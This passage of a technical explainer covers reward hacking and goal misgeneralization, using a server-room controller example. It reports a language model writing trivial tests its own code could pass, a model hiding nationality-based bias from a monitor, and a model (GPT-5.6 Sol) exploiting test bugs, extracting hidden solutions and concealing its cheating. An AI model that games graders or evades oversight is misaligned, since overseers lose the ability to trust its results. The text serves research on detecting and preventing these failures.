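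Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, in correspondence with its designers. The report raised questions that a description of the language model alone would not answer, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the designers to take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. In an earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues recommended making such reports part of external oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties could audit design choices and people could challenge those choices in court.

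Documentation can expose a bad weight, a missing unit or an unexplained change. Because it cannot prove that the training code used the documented reward, an auditor also has to compare the report with the code and recalculate some scores from the logged terms. A reward that passes every check may still be open to hacking.

Reports can also become a formality. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes how US environmental impact statements, required by law since 1970, often served to justify projects instead of holding their planners to account. The paper finds similar weaknesses in documentation for algorithms. China requires companies to file descriptions of some of their algorithms, but two researchers who read part of the filing for the social network Weibo found it so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

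Mehta and colleagues, who include the Reward Reports proposal's lead author, also say that the reports do not track a system's performance over time. They suggest collecting comments from users, sorting them by standard measures and adding the results to each new version. They draw on the impact statements, for which agencies had to respond to every public comment, even those outside the scope of their work. In the server room, a complaint from the office next door about fan noise could reveal an outcome that the designers had not thought to include in the reward.

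## How a policy can satisfy its reward and its limits and still misbehave

The enforcement layer keeps the server room between 18 and 27 °C, and with λ = 4 the written reward is highest at 25 °C. A policy trained on that reward within those limits can still go wrong in two ways. In reward hacking, the written reward is wrong and the policy follows it. In goal misgeneralization, the written reward is right during training, but the policy learns something else that earns the same score during training.

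### Telling the two failures apart

The policy that swings the room between 25.0 and 25.4 °C to collect a bonus is an example of reward hacking. It scores higher than a policy that holds a steady 25 °C, and every change it makes is within the limit |u| ≤ 0.5, but it wears out the compressors.

Goal misgeneralization can occur if the policy also reads the electricity meter. In the simulator, the plant uses 10 kWh per step at 25 °C, so keeping the room at 25 °C and keeping the meter at 10 kWh earn the same score. A few years later, the ageing plant uses 3 kWh more at every temperature, so holding 25 °C scores −13. A policy that learned to keep the meter at 10 kWh lets the room warm to 26 °C, where the plant again uses 10 kWh, and scores −10 − 4 = −14. The limits allow 26 °C, so the layer does not intervene.

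If the operators compare the meter-following policy with a thermostat set to 25 °C, the thermostat scores higher on the written reward. The swinging policy would score higher than the thermostat, because the reward formula itself is faulty. The designers have to remove the bonus to fix the swinging policy, and vary the plant's efficiency during training to fix the meter-following one.

The first experiment on goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. All other rewards are zero, so the reward matches the goal exactly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, which suggests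 that they had learned to move right rather than to seek the coin. The researchers counted this separately from failures of skill, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But someone still has to think of varying the coin's position, or the plant's efficiency in the server room example, before the failure occurs.

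An agent that runs right also picks up many coins by accident, so without a baseline its score could be mistaken for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right collected it 59% of the time, an improvement of only 3.63 percentage points, possibly just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

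### When a written reward is hackable

An auditor might hope to certify that raising the written reward can never make things worse by the intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such a certificate is almost never available. They compare two rewards, where J₁(π) is the average return of policy π under the first and J₂(π) its return under the second. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

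J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An intended reward and a written reward are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under the written reward while lowering it under the intended reward. If no switch within the set does this, the rewards are unhackable on that set.

The theorem has two exceptions. A reward is trivial on a set if all policies in the set have the same return, as they do under a constant reward. Two rewards are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies in the same order. Doubling every reward gives an equivalent reward, and so does adding potential-based shaping. Theorem 1 then reads:

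*In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it.*

Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. The set of all policies that choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, meets this condition. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

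The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some positive margin of the best, however small. It also applies to the set of policies that choose one action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1.

#### Why the theorem holds

The proof rests on visit counts. Let F(s,a) be the discounted number of times that a policy is expected to take action a in state s. Its return is then

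J(π) = sum of R(s,a) · F(s,a) over all states and actions

The reward is linear in the visit counts, so a policy that splits its time between two places receives a weighted average of the rewards it would receive by staying in each.

For the server room, suppose λ = 5 and the operators can quantify their intended goal. They would penalize 27 °C more heavily than the formula does.

| Steady temperature (°C) | Written reward | Intended goal |
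|---|---|---|
| 25 | −10 | −10 |
| 24 | −13 | −13 |
| 27 | −14 | −20 |

The two columns rank the temperatures in the same order, but they can rank mixtures of temperatures differently. A policy that spends a share q of its time at 27 °C and the rest at 25 °C scores −10 − 4q under the written reward and −10 − 10q under the intended goal. It scores higher than holding 24 °C under the written reward if q is below 0.75, but under the intended goal only if q is below 0.3. Any q between those values gives a misranked pair. At q = 0.4, for example, the mixture scores −11.6 under the written reward and −14 under the intended goal, while holding 24 °C scores −13 under both.

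In the earlier comparison of rankings, λ = 5 scored a perfect 1 on four steady temperatures. The rankings agreed because none of the outcomes was a mixture.

The general argument is geometric. If we plot policies by their visit counts, all policies with the same return lie on a straight line, or on a flat surface in higher dimensions. If the lines for two rewards have different slopes, they cross at a policy, and a wedge between them contains policies with a higher return on one reward and a lower return on the other. An open set of policies contains every policy close enough to some policy in it, including some in that wedge. If the lines are parallel, there is no wedge, and the two rewards are either equivalent or rank the policies in exactly opposite orders.

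Mixing action probabilities differs from mixing visit counts. In a corridor, a policy that tosses a coin once to choose a direction and then keeps walking reaches one end, while a policy that tosses a coin at every step wanders around the middle. Skalse and colleagues therefore also prove that an open set of policies produces an open set of visit counts.

#### Finite sets of policies

The result is different for a finite set of policies. By Theorem 2, if the set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

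The proof gradually changes one reward until it reverses the order of two policies, so at some point the two must tie. Suppose the only available policies are the three steady temperatures in the table. With λ = 4, the written reward ranks 27 °C (−12) above 24 °C (−13), which contradicts the intended goal. With λ = 5, the order is correct. At λ = 4.5, both temperatures score −13. The reward then ranks no pair in the wrong order, so it is unhackable, but the tie means it is not equivalent to the intended goal.

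Theorem 2 shows that such a reward exists, but it doesn't show that the designers have written it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

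A reward can be hackable even if training would never find the hack, because the definition counts every misranked pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low written reward and a high true one, and the possibility of such a robot makes the dishwashing reward hackable. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce it.

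### Do action limits escape the theorem?

Action limits remove policies from the set, but the remaining set usually still meets the theorem's condition. For example, at 26.5 °C the enforcement layer permits any change from −0.5 to +0.3, and a policy can still choose among these changes with any probabilities.

To apply Theorem 1 exactly, engineers would first have to round the room's temperatures and actions, for example to tenths of a degree. Even then, policies that never take a forbidden action do not form an open set among all policies, because a slight change to such a policy could give a forbidden action a small probability. We can avoid this problem by treating the enforcement layer as part of the environment, so that the policy may propose anything and the layer changes what the proposals do. Theorem 1 makes no assumptions about what actions do, so once we drop the temperatures that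 the room can no longer reach, it applies to the limited room as it did to the unlimited one.

The theorem does not apply if the limits leave one permitted action in each state, because then there is only one policy and nothing to misrank. It also does not apply if the operators choose from a short list of fixed controllers. An auditor can compare every pair on such a list, and ten controllers make only 45 pairs. The list must stay fixed, because letting a program switch between controllers at random would bring back mixtures of them. Some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set also allow unhackable rewards, but others do not, and Skalse and colleagues do not fully characterize them.

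Limits can restrict how much harm a hack causes. The swinging policy stays between 25.0 and 25.4 °C, so it damages compressors but not servers. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the general point that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still hack its reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, think a safe envelope is sensible for managing a data centre, but expect it to work only where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given outcome.

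### Nine faulty rewards and the merging car

The theorem left open how often training finds a hack. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on them, and scored the policies with a separate "true" reward that stood for the intended goal. They also varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000.

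| Task | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the learned policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving ones. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of those self-driving cars and of the vehicles directly in front of and behind them. The true reward measures how long people take to reach their destinations. The faulty reward measures average speed instead, which seems reasonable because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

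Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. Nobody on the highway had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars travel at 25 metres per second after a merge. If one car stays on the ramp and the other nine can travel at 30, the average across all ten is 27.

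The change came abruptly at a certain network size. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen acceptable values for both rewards and no sign of the change. Limits on acceleration or the distance between cars would not have helped, because a stationary car satisfies both.

Whether a faulty reward lowers the true reward seems to depend on the kind of fault. Four of the nine rewards contained the right quantities with the wrong weights, and only one of these lowered the true reward. Another four replaced or omitted a quantity, and three of them lowered it. The last measured speed on only part of the road and also lowered it. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the server room's λ shows that a wrong weight alone can lower the true reward.

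Larger networks did not always do worse. In Riverraid, one faulty reward was for staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, and so received a high reward for survival.

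In the insulin task, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on whether the patient cares about health or cost. Pan and colleagues trained a policy to minimize a patient's health risk, but took the cost of treatment as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which at $0.32 a unit cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In later experiments on the same task, Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and cost the faulty one.

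### What finer actions did to the true reward

Pan and colleagues also tested how action precision affects reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the policy's requested acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step and kept the network size the same. As they made the step smaller, the faulty reward stayed about constant, but the true reward fell.

This suggests that a policy with more actions to choose from can satisfy the formula in ways that do more harm to the people affected. It does not show that tight action limits prevent hacking, because rounding changes the spacing between actions, while a limit removes actions from the ends of the range. The experiment covered one task, and its policies had no enforcement layer.

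The server room shows why the two can have different effects. Suppose the policy can change the temperature only by multiples of 0.5 °C. It can no longer swing the temperature by 0.4 °C, but it can swing it between 25.0 and 25.5 °C. With the bonus, this earns an average of −9.75, which is still more than it would earn by holding the room steady. If the limit is instead |u| ≤ 0.2, then without disturbances no step can bring the room 0.3 °C closer to 25 °C, so the policy never earns the bonus and this hack no longer works.

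The same limit does little against a reward that favours warmth. With λ = 2, a policy can warm the room from 25 to 26.8 °C in 45 minutes, at 0.2 °C per step, and then keep it there. A tight limit blocks a hack that needs large actions, but only delays a hack that can work through many small actions.

### Language models and the tests that grade them

Much recent reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The grader is then part of the written reward, and a model can pass it without solving the problem.

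Farquhar and colleagues built a small version of this situation, in which a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that it had to run against those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they checked. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but very simple tests, which its code passed easily. The measured reward was high, but the code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows that this kind of hack can arise, but not how often it does in commercial training.

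Verma (2026) describes a similar divergence in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. In one training run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, 16 of them new, of unexpected behaviour that researchers saw first-hand in several branches of machine learning. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection shows that such behaviour occurs in many settings, but its editors chose the cases for their interest, so it can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

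By 2026, models were cheating often enough to disrupt measurements of their abilities. That June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

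The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. It also reports that the model cheated at the highest rate recorded among publicly tested models. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
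|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats has its own bias. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes treats an exploit as skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

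The test also does not show why the model cheats. Its training may have rewarded cheating, which would be reward hacking. Or only honest solutions could pass the training graders, but the model may have learned to pass graders instead of solving problems, which would be goal misgeneralization. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without access to the training tasks. Better graders would remove the incentive to cheat in the first case, but in the second the graders were already sound, and the training needed tasks where passing the grader and solving the problem required different behavior.

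### A dashboard for auditing the reward

The simplest way to catch a hack is to log each reward term separately, alongside other measures that should not get worse as the reward rises. Verma recommends checking these terms whenever the reward rises while evaluation results fall. For the swinging policy, a dashboard of per-step averages would look like this.

| Measure | Steady at 25 °C | Swinging policy |
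|---|---|---|
| Written reward | −10.0 | −9.7 |
| Energy term | −10.0 | −9.4 |
| Warmth term | 0 | −0.8 |
| Bonus for approaching 25 °C | 0 | +0.5 |
| Reversals of the plant per hour (not in the reward) | 0 | 12 |

The total improved by 0.3, but without the bonus it fell by 0.2, so the whole gain comes from a term that was only supposed to guide training. The last row shows the mechanism, and it is on the dashboard only because someone thought of compressor wear.

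Early training logs can be misleadingly good. In one of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiments, the faulty and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell with further training. The operators should keep the dashboard running until training ends, and check it again after enlarging the network.

A measure also becomes less useful if the designers add it to the reward, because the policy can then learn to satisfy the measure itself. Farquhar and colleagues found a version of this problem in a simulated loan office. A language model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor subtracted points for any mention of nationality. The task was designed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

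After ordinary training, the monitor found almost nothing to penalize, yet the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. The monitor's penalty alone would not have revealed this. The researchers exposed it by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the model's performance drop sharply.

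The monitor may not have caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model still hid the nationality. The team suspects the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

### Shortening the optimization horizon

Both the swinging policy and the simple coding tests rely on a first step that pays off later. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, removes this incentive by training each action only on its immediate reward. Ordinary training maximizes the whole return, while MONA maximizes

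r_I(t) + r_A(t)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an approval reward. The approval comes from an overseer who judges, without seeing the outcome, how useful the action is likely to be later.

At 25.0 °C, the swinging policy loses 0.4 points by moving to 25.4 °C, then gets a bonus of 1 for moving back. Over the two steps it earns −19.4, against −20 for staying put. MONA training compares only the first step's rewards, −10.4 for moving and −10 for staying, so the policy it produces stays at 25 °C. This works even if the designers haven't noticed the faulty bonus.

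MONA also removes useful foresight. If a nightly backup is about to heat the room, cooling in advance uses energy now and only prevents warmth later, so a short-sighted policy won't do it unless the operators supply the foresight by approving early cooling. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if operators could judge perfectly how valuable each action is for the future. Real operators can't judge this perfectly, and they won't approve a strategy that nobody understands in advance, even if it is excellent.

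In the coding experiment, MONA produced a lower measured reward than ordinary training but better results on the separate tests. In the loan office, it reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference. In a third experiment, an agent in a grid world could block a camera and then score twice. The agent was more likely to learn this trick when the optimization horizon was longer.

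The approval must not depend on measured outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the result when a frozen copy of the model finished the loan decision, the model went back to encoding nationality. Approval based on the operators' real electricity bill would have a similar weakness.

MONA does not prevent a hack that raises the reward within a single step. With λ = 2, each warmer step immediately scores higher, so a short horizon makes no difference. In the coding experiment, the model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. For hacks that take several steps, MONA removes the incentive but does not guarantee that they will not occur, because a policy might take the first step for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025; they preferred better monitoring.

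### Staying near a reference policy

Another approach is to keep the new policy close to one that people already trust, which *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the base policy. The paper assumes that the written and true rewards are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy.

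A correlation that holds in familiar states can fail in others. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But human drivers rarely park on a highway ramp, so their data do not show whether the correlation still holds when a car parks there.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ΔJ_written / σ_written − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

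Here ΔJ is the new policy's gain in average reward over the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time:

χ² = (sum of μ_new² / μ_base over all states and actions) − 1

where μ is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends on each state and action. If the two policies divide their time identically, χ² is zero.

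Suppose the base policy spends 80% of its time at 24 °C and 20% at 25 °C. Its written reward averages −12.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A new policy splits its time equally between the two temperatures and averages −11.5, a gain of 0.75 standard deviations. If nothing else about the room changes, χ² = 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 − 1 = 0.5625. With r = 0.8, the bound is

(0.75 − 0.6 · 0.75) / 0.8 = 0.375

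so the true reward improves by at least 0.375 of its own standard deviation. Now suppose the new policy also switches the compressors in ways the base policy rarely did, which raises χ² to 2.25. The bound drops to (0.75 − 0.6 · 1.5) / 0.8, or about −0.19, and no longer guarantees an improvement.

To use this in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the square root of χ² from the written reward. The tasks they tested it on included three from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty weight they tried. Values closer to zero are better.

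| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on differences in states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits prevented hacking in all three tasks. In the insulin task, it achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about a tenth. Designers who cannot observe the true reward would also find it harder to choose the best weight.

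Penalizing only differences in actions from the base policy failed to improve on that policy in two tasks. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes actions similar to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that closeness in actions gives no general bound on the true reward. When each episode is a single decision, as when a chatbot is scored on one reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing both the states the policies reach and the actions they take there.

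This may help explain why two of the three detectors in earlier work by Pan and colleagues did little better than guessing in the merging-car task. The detectors looked for hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. These two ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The bound requires an estimate of r, so someone has to judge the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. In practice, another network estimates χ², and the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, so it makes the same assumption about r.

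The bound also applies only if the new policy never visits a state or takes an action that the base policy never would. The server room's thermostat rule, u = 0.5 · (24 − x), eventually holds the room between 23.6 and 24.4 °C. With this rule as the base policy, the bound does not cover a policy that runs the room at 25 °C, even though the written reward is highest there. For the bound to cover 25 °C, the operators would first have to run the room at that temperature under a controller they trust.

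## Testing the trained policy before it is deployed

Random trials estimate how often a trained policy fails under ordinary conditions. A directed search can find failures that random trials would almost never produce. A proof can rule out a failure for every input in a stated range, but only if engineers can write the requirement as a precise condition on the network's output or the plant's state.

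All three need a definition of failure. "The room exceeds 27 °C" is a poor definition for the server room with its enforcement layer, because the layer prevents this whatever the policy proposes. The operators learn more by counting the days on which the room would leave the 18 to 27 °C range without the layer, or the days on which it averages worse than −11 points per step with the layer in place.

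### What 3,000 days without a failure show

Suppose the engineers simulate 3,000 independent days and see no failures. If the policy fails on a share p of days, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

A policy with a failure rate above this bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

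A rate of 0.1% per day is about one failure every 2.7 years. The engineers would need about 10,900 days without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in ten years. A single failure in the original 3,000 days would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The calculation counts the 3,000 days rather than the 864,000 steps they contain. The steps are not independent trials, because the temperature at one step largely determines the temperature at the next. Days are not independent either if the simulator replays the same few weather records.

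The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If one day in 365 is a heat wave and the simulator draws days at that rate, the 3,000 runs include about eight heat waves. Eight heat waves without a failure give an upper bound of 31%, so the policy could fail in almost a third of heat waves and still pass. If the simulator has no heat waves, the test gives no information about them. The engineers can simulate 3,000 heat-wave days separately, but only if they think to test for heat waves.

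Repeated testing weakens the bound too. A policy that fails on 0.1% of days has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the engineers retrain after every failed test and try up to 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor should therefore ask how many policies the engineers tested before the one that passed.

### Policies that differ only in rare states

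Policies that earn the same reward can behave differently, so a test that measures only reward cannot distinguish them. For example, at the break-even value λ = 3, holding the room at 25 °C and swinging it between 25.0 and 25.4 °C are both optimal, but the swinging wears out the compressors.

The swinging is easy to see if it happens every day. Suppose instead that the policy also reads a status code from the plant. The code is set at random each morning to one of 1,000 values and stays the same all day. The policy has 1,000 possible versions, and each swings the room temperature only on days with its own code, so version 1 does it on days with code 1. All versions earn the same return, and the auditor has to find out which one the engineers trained.

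*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves how many queries this takes. In each query, the auditor picks any state and sees the exact probability that the policy would take each action there. For the server room, the auditor could query the state where the temperature is 25.0 °C and the code is 417. Version 417 outputs +0.4 in that state, and every other version outputs 0.

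Let M be the number of versions and b the largest number of versions that give an unusual answer in any one state. Here M = 1,000 and b = 1. After n queries, with nb less than M, the auditor's chance of naming the right version is at most

(nb + 1)/M

To see why, note that n queries can expose at most nb versions. The trained policy is one of these with probability nb/M. Otherwise every answer was the usual one, at least M − nb versions remain, and the auditor can only guess among them. The total is

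nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) · (1/(M − nb)) = (nb + 1)/M

For a 95% chance of success, n + 1 must be at least 950, so the auditor needs 949 queries. If ten versions gave an unusual answer in each state, the bound would drop to 95 queries.

Random trials do worse. Each simulated day has one code, so a test needs 2,995 days for a 95% chance of including the code that triggers the swinging. The 3,000 days of the previous test are just enough to find it, but only if somebody monitors the compressors as well as the score.

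#### The hidden-branch construction

Shihab and colleagues build the same situation in an abstract task. From a starting state, the system moves at random to one of M branches, each a long chain of states. Every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the policy does, so all policies are optimal. Policy i takes action 1 along branch i and action 0 on all other branches. With M = 1,000, any two of these policies differ for only about 0.13% of their discounted time.

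Shihab and colleagues say they designed this example to isolate the difficulty and do not claim that all tasks with rare rewards resemble it. The unusual action is also harmless by design. If it caused damage that the reward measured, the policies would no longer earn exactly the same return, though the difference would be very small if the trigger were rare enough.

A computer can query a small network thousands of times a second, so 949 queries are easy to run. But auditing can be exponentially hard when any combination of on/off signals could be the trigger, because each additional signal doubles M. If the policy reads 20 signals, M is about a million, which is still feasible. With 40 signals, M is about a trillion.

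The auditor also learns less from each query if the policy chooses its actions at random and the auditor sees only one draw at a time. Suppose a policy picks an action 50% of the time in ordinary states and 58% of the time at a hidden trigger. With 1,024 possible triggers, detecting that a trigger exists takes on the order of 1,024/0.08² = 160,000 draws. Shihab and colleagues conservatively allow about 5.5 million for a practical detector.

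#### When auditing is easy

Auditing can be easy even when many policies are equally good. Shihab and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. All 3,432 shortest routes earn the same reward. Half of them start by going right and half by going down, so the first query rules out half of the candidates. The auditor can identify the whole route in 14 queries by following the policy from square to square.

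If a thermostat's trained policy is known to have the form u = 0.5 · (s − x), with one of 1,000 possible set points s, the auditor can calculate s from the answer to a single query. Auditing is easy when the policy's action in one state reveals a lot about its actions in others, and hard when it can behave differently in one state without any sign of this elsewhere. Neural networks can fall into either category, so a smooth plot of the policy's actions in the tested states does not rule out different behaviour in an untested one.

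Shihab and colleagues also consider an auditor who already has a list of the possible behaviours and a set of states that tells them apart. This auditor can identify the policy's behaviour by querying each state in the set. They conclude that the difficulty lies in finding the list. Their own example suggests otherwise, since the auditor knows all 1,000 possible behaviours from the start and still needs almost 1,000 queries.

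#### Using a trusted reference policy

Designers can make the audit easier by giving training a reason to prefer one of the equally good policies. Suppose they trust a reference policy π₀, which is itself optimal. They then train on

J(π) − k · D(π, π₀)

where J is the return, k is the weight of the penalty and D is the total variation distance. To calculate D, one adds up the absolute differences between the shares of time that the two policies spend on each state and action, and halves the sum. It is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for behaviour with nothing in common.

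The reference policy earns the best possible return and incurs no penalty. If another policy's penalized score is within α of the reference policy's, its penalty is at most α, so D ≤ α/k. Shihab and colleagues checked this on all 252 shortest routes across a 6 × 6 grid, with α = 0.01. Sixteen routes were within this tolerance at a penalty weight of k = 0.02, four at k = 0.03, and only the reference route at k = 0.1.

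Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on visits, described in the previous section, similarly relies on a trusted policy. Both guarantees concern shares of time, so they are weakest for rare behaviour. A version that swings the room on one day in 1,000 is only 0.001 away from a reference that never swings it. To exclude that version, the designers would need α/k below 0.001 and would have to train well enough for α to be small. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that large systems would need a reliable way to estimate the distance.

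### Searching for failures by regret

When there are too many conditions to test, a program can search for those in which the policy does badly. The search can target low scores, though a low score may only mean that the conditions were hard.

The policy from the previous section that learned to keep the electricity meter at 10 kWh shows the difference between a low score and a fault in the policy. With λ = 4 and the room starting at 18 °C, the first step scores −31. No controller may warm the room by more than 0.5 °C per step, so even the best one averages about −21 over the first 14 steps. The meter-following policy warms the room just as fast and scores just as well. On the ageing plant, the same policy scores −14 per step, while a thermostat set to 25 °C would score −13. A search for low scores would return the cold start, where no controller could do better, and miss the ageing plant,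 where the policy is at fault.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, therefore search for high regret. Their system, REGUARD, calculates the regret of a scenario e as

regret(e) = J(best reference policy in e) − J(learned policy in e)

For the server room, regret is zero for the cold start and 1 point per step for the ageing plant.

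#### The two-level search

The search has two levels. The outer level chooses a scenario, a sequence of conditions over time, such as the bandwidth of a network link at each moment. Operators set bounds on these conditions to keep the search realistic. The inner level runs several established hand-written controllers in that scenario and takes the best result as the reference. The outer level receives the regret as its reward and learns through reinforcement learning to choose scenarios with higher regret.

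Hè and colleagues ran every controller under identical conditions but in a separate copy of the network, because a controller's actions change the queues and delays it later observes. For one of their controllers, this meant running four emulated links in step.

The best hand-written controller may fall short of the best possible one, so the measured regret understates the true regret. A large measured regret is therefore solid evidence of a fault. Hè and colleagues also prove that the scenario found comes close to the worst one, but how close depends on how well the outer search worked and how good the reference controllers were. Neither error is known in practice, so failing to find a scenario with large regret is much weaker evidence about the policy than finding one.

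#### Failures in three network controllers

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared link, and Park assigns incoming jobs to servers. According to the abstract, each lost 43–64% of the achievable performance in the scenarios that REGUARD found.

| Controller | Gap in normal conditions | Gap in the scenarios found | Share of the gap that the first repair rules removed |
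|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 85.0% |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% |

The detailed results support the percentages for Sage and Park but show Pensieve's gap only on a logarithmic scale. Elsewhere, they list Park's gap as 33.5%. The gaps in normal conditions are so small that ordinary tests would have given little warning in either case.

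For Sage, REGUARD found a gap 1.6 times as large as the one found by random testing, the strongest competing method. For Park, it found a gap about six times as large as the best competitor's. The advantage of a directed search thus depends on what share of the possible conditions triggers the fault.

The fault the search exposed in Park was easy to understand. When a few large jobs arrived, followed by many small ones, Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers sat idle. The best reference controller sent 81% of the small jobs to the fast servers. In normal conditions, Park sent only 5.6% of all jobs to the slow server that it overloaded in these scenarios.

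#### Rules that repair the policy

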